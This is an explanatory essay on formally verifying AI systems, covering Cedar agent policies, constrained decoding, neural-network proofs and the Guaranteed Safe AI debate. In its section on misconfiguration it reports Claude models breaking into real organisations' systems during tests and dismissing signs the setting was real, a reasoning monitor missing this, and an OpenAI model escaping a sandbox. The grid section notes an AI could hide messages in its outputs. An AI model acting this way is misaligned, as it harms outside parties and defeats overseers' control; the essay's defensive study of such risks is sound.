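Amazon Web Services (AWS) already offers permission checks for agents that use Cedar, an open-source language it developed for writing access rules. Cedar allows a request only if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does.

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in which only a user called John may process refunds, of $500 or less. Simplified, the rule is:

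```
permit (user, process_refund, refund_gateway)
when { user is "John" && amount < 500 }
```

This rule refuses a refund of exactly $500, which the English requirement allows. The error is harmless, but no proof about Cedar could have revealed it, because Cedar applies the rule as written.

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of Cedar. A short, readable model in Lean serves as the specification, and customers run a longer, more practical version in Rust. The proofs cover only the Lean model. They establish seven properties, including that a "forbid" rule always overrides a "permit" rule, that the order of the rules makes no difference, and that every decision terminates. The engineers use differential fuzzing tests to check that the two versions agree on millions of random policies and requests. They run each test for six hours a day.

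| Part of Cedar | Lean model | Production code in Rust |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator and authoriser, which decide requests | 897 lines, with proofs | 4,877 lines, tested against the model |
| Validator, which checks rules for type errors | 532 lines, with proofs | 6,702 lines, tested against the model |
| Parser, which reads the text of the rules | None | 4,114 lines, tested on its own |

Work on the proofs revealed four bugs, all in the validator. One made it run forever on inputs so rare that random testing had missed them. The tests found another 21 bugs in various parts of the system but missed others, including a mistake in how the Rust code decided whether one item belonged to another, such as a user to a group. A proof about the Rust code would have had to rule this mistake out, but in 2024, before language models began proving properties of compiled programs, Disselkoen and colleagues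 judged that the tools for such proofs were not ready.

AWS previewed its service for agents in December 2025 and fully released it in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*). A gateway between the agent and its tools blocks every call that no rule permits. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* recommends treating the language model as an untrusted actor, much as Moon and Varshney do. The model cannot alter the login token that provides a customer's status, but it does supply details such as the size of an order, so the rules have to limit those details.

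Administrators can describe what they want in English, and a language model translates it into Cedar. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes doing the same with an agent's existing instructions. AWS then checks the result with Cedar Analysis, which converts the rules into formulas for an automatic solver. According to *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), in June 2025 AWS released a version of this converter that had been verified in Lean.

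The analysis can find a rule that permits everything, or one that permits nothing because it requires a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum". It can also compare two versions of a policy. In AWS's example, a shop gives discounts on orders of 50 items or more, except for limited editions. Somebody then limits the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets a discount, even though the added condition looks like a restriction. The solver reports that the new policy is more permissive, and a person has to decide whether that was the intention.

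### Rules that depend on earlier actions

Cedar evaluates each request by itself, so it cannot express a 24-hour cap on transfers. In late July 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to what the agent has already done. An example in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* permits transfers only while the total requested in the past 24 hours is below 60,000.

InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a mistake that is easy to make in such rules. Suppose the cap is $5,000 and an agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at once. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is still zero when it checks each request, and all three go through. If it adds up requests, it refuses the third. The payment function above avoids the mistake by updating its log before it sends the money, but this means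 a failed payment still uses up part of the allowance.

Dogwood's rules can refer to the past, but Cedar Analysis does not work on rules that do, so nobody can check them for contradictions in the same way. The rules also depend on accurate timestamps and a trustworthy record of events. In AWS's service, each total covers only one session, and AWS warns that such a limit is not a hard limit on the caller. The payment function's invariant needs a log that covers the whole account. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, changing such a rule also ends the open sessions, and new ones start with an empty history.

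Agenra, built by Shivakumar and colleagues, has a core with proofs, written in Lean, that counts how often an agent has used each permission. The compiled core checks the agent's calls, so there is no separate Rust program to compare with the Lean code. The Python layer that translates the rules and passes on the calls has no proofs, and the theorems assume that calls arrive one at a time.

Shivakumar and colleagues were particularly interested in what happens when a developer changes the rules. Widening a permission can both break legitimate work and allow something that was forbidden. For example, an agent may have one permission to delete file B once and a second to delete file A once, in a system that uses the first permission that fits. The agent can delete A and then B. If a developer widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses it up, and the agent can no longer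 delete B. It can, however, now delete A twice, which the old rules did not allow. Of 51 changes that the team wrote as tests, Agenra certified all 21 that kept every existing workflow intact and none of the 30 that did not. This certificate does not show that a change is safe. Raising the limit on sending a report from one to two, for instance, preserves every workflow but also permits a second send.

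*Stop Means Stop* (2026) reports a more limited project that verified only the small piece of logic that decides whether an agent's call may start. The project also compared the running program with the formal model on every case up to a small size. The work uncovered two faults that earlier testing had missed.

### When the configuration is wrong

In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. In each test, a model had to retrieve a piece of information from a target machine. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the test environment (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Neither company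 knew that the models had internet access until the review.

The September assessment added a fourth incident, which had happened in January but was discovered only in August. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Anthropic had at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also acted recklessly and dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

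Anthropic had started its review because OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment through a previously unknown software vulnerability. A proof about the isolation software might have prevented that escape, but it would not have helped Anthropic, whose models used a connection that was already open. A firewall can meet its specification and still let traffic through if someone has configured it to.

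Anthropic writes that carefully checking every internet route before the tests, and monitoring the tests live, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. A network configuration is finite data, so a tool can search it for routes to the outside. AWS already uses automated reasoning on network configurations. The tool would have to examine the configuration actually in use, including on a partner's machines, and repeat the check whenever it changes.

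Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. One type reads a model's written reasoning after the event. It would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. A rule that blocked every address outside the exercise would have applied regardless of what the model concluded or wrote.

An isolation check would not have prevented a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and that it took unauthorised actions on real systems. To prevent those actions, a wrapper would have needed a rule stating which systems the model was allowed to use.

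## What can be proven about a language model itself

Proofs about a wrapper cannot show that the model inside it does its job well, for example by choosing the right supplier. Researchers have also tried to prove properties of models directly. They can fully guarantee the format of an output, but have made much less progress on guaranteeing its content.

### Guaranteeing a format

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a program then picks one. In constrained decoding, as *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) explains, the program first sets the probability of every token that would break the required format to zero and scales up the others so that they again add up to 1.

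Suppose the assistant is filling in a payment form whose currency field accepts only GBP or EUR. The model gives USD a probability of 60%, GBP 30% and EUR 10%. The program removes USD and rescales the other two, so GBP rises to 75% and EUR to 25%.

The check also has to look ahead, because a token can seem fine when it is added but leave no valid way to finish the text. *ChopChop* (2025) therefore requires the text so far to be "completable", meaning that some continuation would make it valid. The empty text is completable, and the program permits only tokens that keep the text completable. If the program also stops only when the text is valid, every finished output has the right format, whatever the model's weights are. A length limit can still break this guarantee by cutting the text off before it is valid.

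A tool compiles a grammar for the format into a state machine and works out which tokens each state permits. Tokens do not line up with the grammar's symbols. For example, a single token may contain a closing quotation mark, a comma and the next opening quotation mark. *Weave of Formal Thought* (2026) reports that researchers have identified this mismatch as a primary source of errors, so the code that handles it is an important part of the trusted base.

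Constrained decoding slows generation by varying amounts. In tests on small models, *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) found that it took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as ordinary generation. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports a method that runs at close to normal speed after preprocessing the grammar.

A valid format does not guarantee correct content. If the invoice above was in dollars, the model's most probable answer was right, and the constraint replaced it with a wrong answer in the required format. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a valid database query can still be the wrong query. Researchers have extended the method from formats to program behaviour. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* describes generating scripts that are certain to terminate and run without errors,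 though such scripts can still do the wrong thing.

### Robustness to small changes

Most proofs about the weights of a network concern robustness. For example, a proof might show that changing the brightness of each pixel by less than 1% never alters an image classifier's answer. There are too many such images to test, so verifiers use bound propagation, a form of abstract interpretation that carries ranges of values through the network layer by layer.

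Take a network with two inputs and two neurons that answers "yes" when its score is positive:

```
a = max(0, x + y)
b = max(0, x - y)
score = a - 2b
```

For *x* = 2 and *y* = 1, *a* is 3, *b* is 1 and the score is 1. Suppose we want to prove that the answer stays "yes" if each input changes by up to 0.2. With simple ranges, *a* lies between 2.6 and 3.4 and *b* between 0.6 and 1.4, so the score could be as low as 2.6 − 2.8 = −0.2, and the proof fails. But *a* is lowest when *x* is 1.8, and *b* is highest when *x* is 2.2, so the two cannot happen together.

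Linear bound propagation avoids this by tracking formulas in *x* and *y* instead of ranges. Both neurons are on for all of these inputs, so the score equals (*x* + *y*) − 2(*x* − *y*), or 3*y* − *x*. Its lowest value is 2.4 − 2.2 = 0.2, so the answer is proven. If the inputs can change by up to 0.3, the lowest value is −0.2, which occurs at *x* = 2.3 and *y* = 0.7, so the network is not robust to changes of that size.

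A neuron that is on for some inputs and off for others has no single linear formula, so the verifier encloses its output between straight lines. If the neuron's weighted sum *u* lies between −1 and 3, its output is at most 0.75 × (*u* + 1). This bound is exact at both ends of the range but 0.75 too high when *u* is 0. These errors add up from layer to layer. When the final bound is too loose, the verifier treats "on" and "off" as separate cases, as Reluplex does.

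The main track of *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* contained 3,373 problems. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to another 1,182, which left 6% unsolved. The best results on four of the benchmarks were:

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proven | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
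| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Image classifiers with 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove something about it. Some of the problems for VGG-16 let only one pixel change. The vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, have fewer than a thousandth as many parameters as VGG-16, yet α,β-CROWN solved only 123 of their 200 problems. Another tool, ACT, is credited with solving all 200, but a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed on this benchmark because its makers had removed most of the problems with counterexamples. The organisers penalised ACT for ten answers on other benchmarks.

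The competition does not yet require verifiers to produce proofs that a small independent program can check, although the organisers hope to require this eventually. A user therefore has to trust the whole verifier. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months, mostly with Claude Opus 4.8, finished second with no penalties, while the fourth-placed tool had 94.

Language models are harder still to verify. Their attention heads compare the current token (the query) with each earlier token by multiplying two lists of numbers, both of which depend on the input. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proved that finding the exact worst case for a single head is NP-hard even with two tokens, if the query can vary, so no known method is fast in every case. The paper's approximate method gave bounds that were typically 4 to 20 times tighter than linear bound propagation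 on the heads of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but it handles only one head at a time.

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) attempted a proof about the whole of the smallest version of GPT-2 (124 million parameters). For 20 of 50 samples, they certified that small changes to the input could not alter the most likely next token. The calculation uses an error that they estimated by sampling and then doubled for safety, so the result is strong evidence rather than a strict proof.

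The changes were also very small. GPT-2 represents each token as 768 numbers, and the certificates cover changes of up to 0.002 in each number. Zhang and colleagues calculate that changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different token. No other text lies within that range, so each certificate covers only one prompt that a person could type.

A larger range would not solve the problem, because distance between these numbers does not correspond to differences in meaning. "Pay this invoice" and "Do not pay this invoice" share most of their words but require opposite actions, while "Please settle the attached bill" should have the same effect as the first without sharing any of its words. Checking a list of alternative wordings suits text better, and Ataei shows that the exact worst case for one head is easy to compute for a list of substitute tokens. But someone has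 to write the list, and an attacker can use a wording that isn't on it.

### Proofs from knowledge of how a network works

A different kind of proof covers all possible inputs and gives a minimum for the network's average accuracy. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues introduced the method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using a toy task in which a transformer must output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The network has one attention head and 8,320 parameters, calculated from its stated dimensions. Gross and colleagues trained 151 such networks, which averaged 99.92% accuracy.

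There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can find the exact accuracy by trying them all. A language model has too many possible inputs for that. Gross and colleagues wanted to know whether understanding how a network works could make a proof of its accuracy shorter.

The researchers used mechanistic interpretability, which means examining a network's weights to work out the algorithm it has learned. In this network, the attention head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by 1, so the largest number gets most of the attention. The head then copies what it attends to.

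One of their proofs uses the fact that such a network mixes the contributions of its inputs in a simple way. Suppose the input is 20, 7, 30, 12. If the network is right whenever the 7 is replaced by another 20, or the 20 by another 7, and in a few similar cases, then it must be right on the original too. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. Shorter proofs replace more of the calculation with worst-case estimates:

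| Proof | Approximate operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat all sufficiently small numbers alike | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also use a cheaper estimate of the attention scores | 2 million | 31.6% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. For even shorter proofs, the guaranteed accuracy drops quickly because they must assume that every part they do not examine behaves as badly as possible. The networks themselves perform no worse. Gross and colleagues found that the small errors from these assumptions compound. When they simplified each of four matrices separately, the worst-case error in the matrices' product was orders of magnitude larger than the real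 error, and the proof guaranteed practically nothing.

A network with a proven accuracy of 95.3% can still fail on almost 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and an attacker would look for those.

Later work extended the method to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studied networks that learn to combine operations such as rearrangements of five objects. It argued that earlier explanations of these networks were incomplete, and showed that a better explanation gave a higher proven accuracy with a shorter proof. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) analysed a type of layer that Gross and colleagues had left out. It found that the layer's neurons together approximate an integral, and used this to bound the layer's behaviour without running it on every input.

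*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes how one could in principle build such a proof from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into simpler features. Each layer's error bound includes the previous layer's error multiplied by the most the layer can magnify a difference. If the first error is 0.01 and each layer can double it, the bound after 12 more layers is about 41, which would be useless for most purposes.

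The method has so far been more successful for grading explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) counts an explanation as good if it leads to a short proof of high accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also used their certificates to test explanations. Earlier researchers had put two heads in GPT-2's first layer in the same category because both attend to the earlier copy of a repeated word. Under very small changes to the input, one head certifiably kept its main target on all 60 test prompts and the other on only one. Unlike the results for the whole network, these results do not depend on sampling. They could help a developer decide which explanations to trust, but they do not show that the model's output is safe.

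### Replacing the network with a program

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark suggests training a network to do a task, having an AI system extract the algorithm the network learned, and proving the resulting program correct. The network can then be discarded, so no proof about its weights is needed.

His example is the addition of binary numbers. He and his colleague Ziming Liu trained a recurrent network, which reads its input one step at a time, to do this. An automated method then turned what the network had learned into Python code, and they proved in Dafny that the algorithm adds any two numbers correctly. Such a program might look like this:

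```
carry = 0
for each column, from right to left:
    total = top digit + bottom digit + carry
    write the remainder of total / 2
    carry = 1 if total >= 2, otherwise 0
write carry
```

The loop invariant is that after *n* columns, the number written so far plus carry × 2ⁿ equals the sum of the parts already read. For 3 + 1, or 11 + 01 in binary, the first column gives 0 with a carry of 1, and 0 + 1 × 2 = 1 + 1. The second column also gives 0 with a carry of 1, and 0 + 1 × 4 = 3 + 1.

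This approach has an advantage over the compact proofs in that nobody has to show that the program matches the network, since only the program will run. But the examples are tiny. Tegmark calls his network a toy example and does not give its size. Gross and colleagues describe similar work by Michaud and others on "2-dimensional" recurrent networks, and call their own transformers significantly larger.

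Addition also has an obvious specification. A tool might extract a program from a network that has learned to recognise suspicious invoices, but there would be no formula for "suspicious" to check the program against. Tegmark expects that most of a large language model's parameters store facts and that developers could separate these from a small algorithmic part, but a proof about the algorithm would not show that the facts were true.

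In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of Hypothesis, a popular software-testing library, also objects that ordinary software will not outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. Developers should use ordinary software where it does as well, but they will still have to deal with the risks of the remaining networks. The talk also calls formal verification of a model's weights completely intractable, even for a model with only a few billion parameters. The largest network in the 2026 competition had 138 million parameters.

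### Specifying part of honesty

Faster tools would not remove the need for a specification. None of the projects above tried to prove that a model is honest or harmless, and it is hard to see what statement they could have proven. Proving that a model never writes anything false would require a formal account of every fact it might mention. If the specification were instead that it never writes anything it believes to be false, the proof would need a way to read the model's beliefs from its weights. Tegmark mentions that researchers have found internal representations of which sentences a model treats as true, but a proof would have to establish that these representations match its beliefs on every input. Harmlessness is hard to specify because harm depends on circumstances outside the text. For example, a dose of medicine that helps one patient can kill another.

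Developers do not need to define honesty to prove that a chatbot does something an honest system would do, such as admitting to being a machine when a user asks. The competition's sentence classifiers come from the safeNLP benchmark, whose makers chose this behavior partly because EU law requires such disclosure. The benchmark also includes a second set of sentences about medical questions.

A developer could use such a classifier as a filter. Whenever the classifier recognises the question, the wrapper sends a fixed reply, "I am an AI system", instead of the model's answer. It is easy to prove that the wrapper does this, but harder to prove that the classifier recognises the question however the user phrases it.

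In safeNLP, each question has variants with typing errors, different words or a new sentence structure, and a language model turns each variant into 30 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point. The classifier must output "yes" everywhere in the smallest box that contains these points. With two coordinates instead of 30, variants at (1, 1) and (3, 2) would give a box that also contains (3, 1), although perhaps no sentence has those coordinates.

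Across both sets of sentences, the best tools proved that the classifier says "yes" throughout 418 of the 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. Some of those counterexamples may not correspond to any sentence, so the classifier could be better than this suggests. But the proofs don't cover the language model that produces the numbers, and a user's wording may fall outside every box. A classifier that said "yes" to everything would also pass all 1,080 checks, and the chatbot would then answer every message by saying it is an AI system. The developer would need ordinary tests to rule that out.

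The partial specification is still useful because it covers more variants than anyone could test and shows where the classifier fails. For this rule, though, the developer could instead have the wrapper display "You are talking to an AI system" at the top of every conversation, which requires no classifier and is much easier to prove.

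## Proposals to prove limits on effects in the physical world

A wrapper can check a payment before it goes out, but it cannot determine whether an action will injure somebody next week. Proving anything about such effects requires a mathematical description of the world outside the computer. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposed basing the safety of powerful AI on such descriptions. Its 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Critics soon questioned whether such guarantees are possible.

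### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Guaranteed Safe AI has three components. A world model predicts the effects of each action the AI might take. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable and can limit the probability of a bad outcome. A verifier checks that the AI's output satisfies the specification according to the world model, which doesn't require proving anything about the AI's weights. The output takes effect only if it passes this check.

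Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. World models range from a black-box simulator trained on data to a model with a proof that it agrees with the laws of physics. They sort verifiers into eleven grades, from no quantitative guarantee to a proof short enough for a person to read, and consider only the top three strong enough for their purposes. The lowest of these three is a systematic search with a formula for how much it has not yet covered.

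The world model has to account for what engineers don't know. It uses probabilities only where engineers can justify them. If they can't justify one for what a particular person will do, the model includes everything the person might do, and the proof has to hold in every case. The ACAS X model treated its pilot this way, although it assumed that aircraft flew in idealised straight lines.

The model may still be wrong. Suppose that in any given minute it has at most one chance in 1,000 of being wrong, whatever happened before. If the verifier proves a plan safe for five minutes, the plan has at least a 99.5% chance (0.999⁵) of actually being safe for that time. For a whole day, or 1,440 minutes, this lower bound is only 24%. Renewing the five-minute guarantee 288 times doesn't improve the bound for the day, because the model could still be wrong in any of those minutes.

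A shorter horizon therefore helps only if someone uses the renewals to correct the model or to stop. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring the system for signs that the model is inaccurate and switching to a trusted backup when such signs appear. If this caught 99% of model errors before they did harm, the figure for the day would rise to 98.6%. The backup also needs careful design, because a moving car can't safely be left without a controller.

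### Machines that refuse to act without a proof

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), written a year earlier by two of the same researchers, made a different proposal, which was to build formal rules into the equipment that a dangerous AI would need. Under its "provable contracts", secure hardware checks that an action complies with a rule before a device carries it out. Without a proof of compliance, a graphics processor would not run a program and a drone would not take off. The AI could write the proof itself.

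Proving that a DNA synthesiser refuses unauthorised orders requires a model of the hardware and of what an attacker can do to it, but not of how viruses spread. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the chips, so the proposal includes devices that detect tampering and erase their own cryptographic keys. Guaranteed Safe AI instead tries to limit the consequences of an action, which is usually much harder.

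Tegmark and Omohundro sometimes made the harder kind of claim. In their bioterrorism scenario, design software refuses to produce anything that isn't "provably safe for humans". They also wrote that anyone who wants to be sure an AI never lies or invents bioweapons must run only versions that provably obey those requirements. Much of the later criticism concerns these passages.

### Can anyone model enough of the world?

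Andrew Dickson made the most detailed criticism, addressing both papers. His first premise is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, so a proof about the physical world needs complete rules for the relevant part of it. Biology has no such rules. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Society is even harder to model. To prove that a chatbot's answer will not mislead anyone, a modeller would have to know who will read it and what they will do with it.

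Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, replied to Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025). She argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation because it includes every outcome that could happen and some that could not.

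It is hard to make the model narrow enough to be useful. A prediction that the temperature will stay below 5,000 degrees is sound, but no verifier could use it to approve anything. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the testing library Hypothesis, called it "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations are feasible for these problems. Another commenter asked what a sound overapproximation of human psychology would look like. Ammann had already conceded much of this. She does not think the approach suits chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. She recommends it for fields that scientists understand well and where small causes do not have large, unpredictable effects. The two sides therefore disagree more about engineering and biology than about society.

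Dickson's second premise is that a prediction needs data about the present as well as rules. When scientists at Google mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, they produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even perfect physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells. Ammann answers that the model can start from a range of possible states. This works if the range stays narrow for long enough, which depends on the system.

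The third premise is that there is no precedent for such proofs. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in its onboard software would not make it fail, but they proved nothing about the landing. Manufacturers of self-driving cars likewise cannot prove that their cars will not crash. Dickson concludes that we can expect, at most, guarantees about rough approximations of the world "over short periods of time".

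The lack of precedent is a good reason to doubt that strong guarantees will come soon, but it does not show that they are impossible. Dickson also attributes a promise of zero failures to the whole field. That fits the passages from Tegmark and Omohundro, but Dalrymple and colleagues would accept a proof that the chance of harm is below, say, 1%.

### Hatfield-Dodds and the replies

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that if a proof relies on a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality, and could instead spend that time working out directly what might go wrong. He also thinks that requiring a synthesiser to prove its DNA safe for humans is about a thousand years ahead of microbiology. He doesn't think building AI systems that only answer questions would help either, because a user could turn one into an agent with a simple loop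 that asks it for the best next action and feeds the answer to a robot.

Omohundro replied in the discussion below Ammann's article. He agreed that proofs about the weights of large language models are unlikely to be practical, and said this was why the two papers put a gatekeeper between the model and the world. In response to the objection that reality is too complicated, he pointed out that engineers design things so that simple models are good enough. Chip makers, for example, follow design rules that make a circuit behave as intended. He also said the 2023 paper had never proposed software that works out which DNA sequences are safe. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show that the machine makes nothing else. This is a much more realistic proposal, though the phrase "provably safe for humans" gave critics reason to expect software that judges safety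 itself.

Hatfield-Dodds was not persuaded. He complained that advocates talk about well-understood, closed systems when they discuss feasibility, but about near-future AI when they explain why the work matters. He approved of monitoring but thought it would be pointless for anyone who had a guarantee. Line 14 is a counterexample, since it had both proofs and a coded processor. His complaint that the agenda is "vaporware", and his request for a demonstration, are harder to answer.

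Ammann argues that a guarantee over a short horizon can still be enough if a backup is ready. In the design she describes, an advanced controller runs the system while a simpler, trusted one stands by. As with ACAS X's "safeable" advisories, the verifier only has to prove, a few steps ahead, that the trusted controller could still bring the system back to safety. Whether this works depends on what the AI controls.

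### Balancing a power grid for five minutes

In a small example grid, supply and demand are both 1,000 megawatts (MW). An AI sets the output of the power stations, and a battery can cover a gap of up to 70 MW in either direction. The specification is that the gap must never exceed 70 MW. The world model has only one rule, that demand changes by at most 10 MW a minute, so it doesn't predict when individual people will use electricity.

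Every five minutes the AI proposes a plan. The verifier checks six minutes ahead, so that a conventional controller has a minute to take over if the next plan fails. Suppose the AI proposes to leave the power stations at 1,000 MW:

- After six minutes, demand is between 940 and 1,060 MW. The gap is at most 60 MW, and the verifier accepts the plan.
- If the AI instead wants to raise output by 30 MW immediately, the surplus could reach 90 MW, and the verifier rejects the plan.
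- If the AI wants to keep output at 1,000 MW for an hour, demand could change by 600 MW, and the verifier rejects that plan too.

After the five minutes, the operator measures demand again. If it is 1,020 MW, the next check starts from that number instead of a range 100 MW wide. The measurements also test the model. If demand rises by 25 MW in one minute, the rule is false, and the conventional controller should take over at once. The short horizon helps here because uncertainty grows slowly, measurements remove it, and there is a safe alternative.

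The AI could still leave the grid 10 MW short all day, and every plan would pass, because the gap would be at most 70 MW after six minutes. But a 100 MWh battery covering the shortfall would be empty after ten hours, and the conventional controller would then have no stored energy to use. The specification must therefore also require the battery to hold enough charge for the conventional controller to take over. A power station could also fail and remove 300 MW in a second. This is unlikely in any particular five minutes, but there are 288 such periods a day, so the model has to include such failures and the operator has to hold enough reserve for them.

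An AI could also send a hidden message through its choice of output, since the verifier would accept anything from 990 to 1,010 MW. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the proposed solution is the only correct one, so that the AI can only give it or withhold it. On this grid, the specification could require the cheapest acceptable plan, provided that no two plans tie for the lowest cost.

Real grids are far more complicated, but there is demand for such guarantees. NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, is working with several companies to bring AI into its control room and has a separate project on verification and validation. The University of Oxford describes a method in which many AI controllers learn to coordinate grid devices, and says industry has not adopted it because it lacks safety guarantees.

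### Judging whether a DNA sequence is harmless

Suppose an AI designs a DNA sequence and asks a laboratory to make it, and the specification is that the sequence must not harm anyone. A guarantee that covers only the first five minutes after synthesis is easy to prove, even for smallpox, because the DNA is still in its tube. The shorter time limit makes the proof easier by leaving out the period in which the harm would happen.

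Renewing the guarantee also does little to help. After five minutes of running a power grid, its operators can see how demand has changed, but watching a virus in a tube for that long doesn't show what it would do in a human body. The laboratory can destroy the tube, but no backup controller can recall a virus once it has spread. The laboratory could keep the sample locked up and test it before each renewal, but the evidence of safety would then come from the tests rather than the proof.

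Ammann proposes an easier way to show that a virus can't infect people. A verifier could examine every protein the virus makes together with every protein on the surface of human cells, and check that no pair would let the virus into a cell. For each pair, the verifier would need to model only a tiny patch of the cell's surface, instead of a whole body over several years. This test is a sound overapproximation, and it would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work. Ammann acknowledges that the complete system she has in mind is too hard for current technology. The test also covers only part of the specification that Dalrymple and colleagues give for DNA synthesis, because that specification includes sequences that people could use to produce toxic chemicals.

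Omohundro's list of permitted sequences removes the need to model biology, because the machine only has to compare each order with the list. This makes it a boundary property, like the limit on payments. The proof can cover every possible order without a time limit, so for DNA a narrower rule achieves far more than a shorter time horizon. But a biosafety board has to judge each sequence, researchers have to wait for its approval, and the machine will make any dangerous sequence that is listed by mistake. A customer might also order two permitted fragments and join them elsewhere, much as an assistant can split an invoice.

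### What became of ARIA's programme

The largest test of these ideas was supposed to come from ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Its £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and is due to finish at the end of 2027. Ammann has since taken over as director, and in May 2026 she published a revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann). Most of the original plan has changed:

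| | Original plan | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for writing models, specifications and proofs | Support for AI that controls physical systems | A broader toolkit, with more money |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one organisation to develop the AI | Cancelled |
| Applications | Energy networks, clinical trials, telecommunications | Cybersecurity first |
| Wider aim | Agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers | A society that is more resilient to AI risks |

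In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that AI companies would soon develop, without ARIA's help, most of the abilities the programme needed. He had also expected that probably none of the applicants for the £18 million would succeed, and ARIA moved the money to the tools.

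ARIA had hoped the programme would show that gatekeepers were a safer way to release powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. ARIA therefore dropped a second round of funding for physical applications in 2026, though it let the first-round projects finish. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

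None of these reasons involves a failed attempt to model a power grid, so the change is weak evidence for Dickson's view that such guarantees are out of reach. But it moves the programme towards proofs about software, which have precedents such as seL4. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in late 2025 was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. This would protect physical infrastructure without a proof about electricity or water, and it is close to what Omohundro recommends.

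The toolkit could still be useful for physical systems later. Ammann's plan includes neural certificates, which can remove the time limit from a guarantee. Suppose that each second, a controller halves any deviation from a grid's normal frequency of 50 hertz (Hz), and disturbances add at most 0.05 Hz. If the deviation is at most 0.1 Hz now, it will be at most 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1 Hz a second later, and the same argument applies to every later second. For a real grid controlled by a neural network, no engineer could find such a limit by hand. Under the plan, AI would search for a mathematical function that proves one, and a small trusted program would check it. The guarantee would still hold only if disturbances stayed within their assumed limit.

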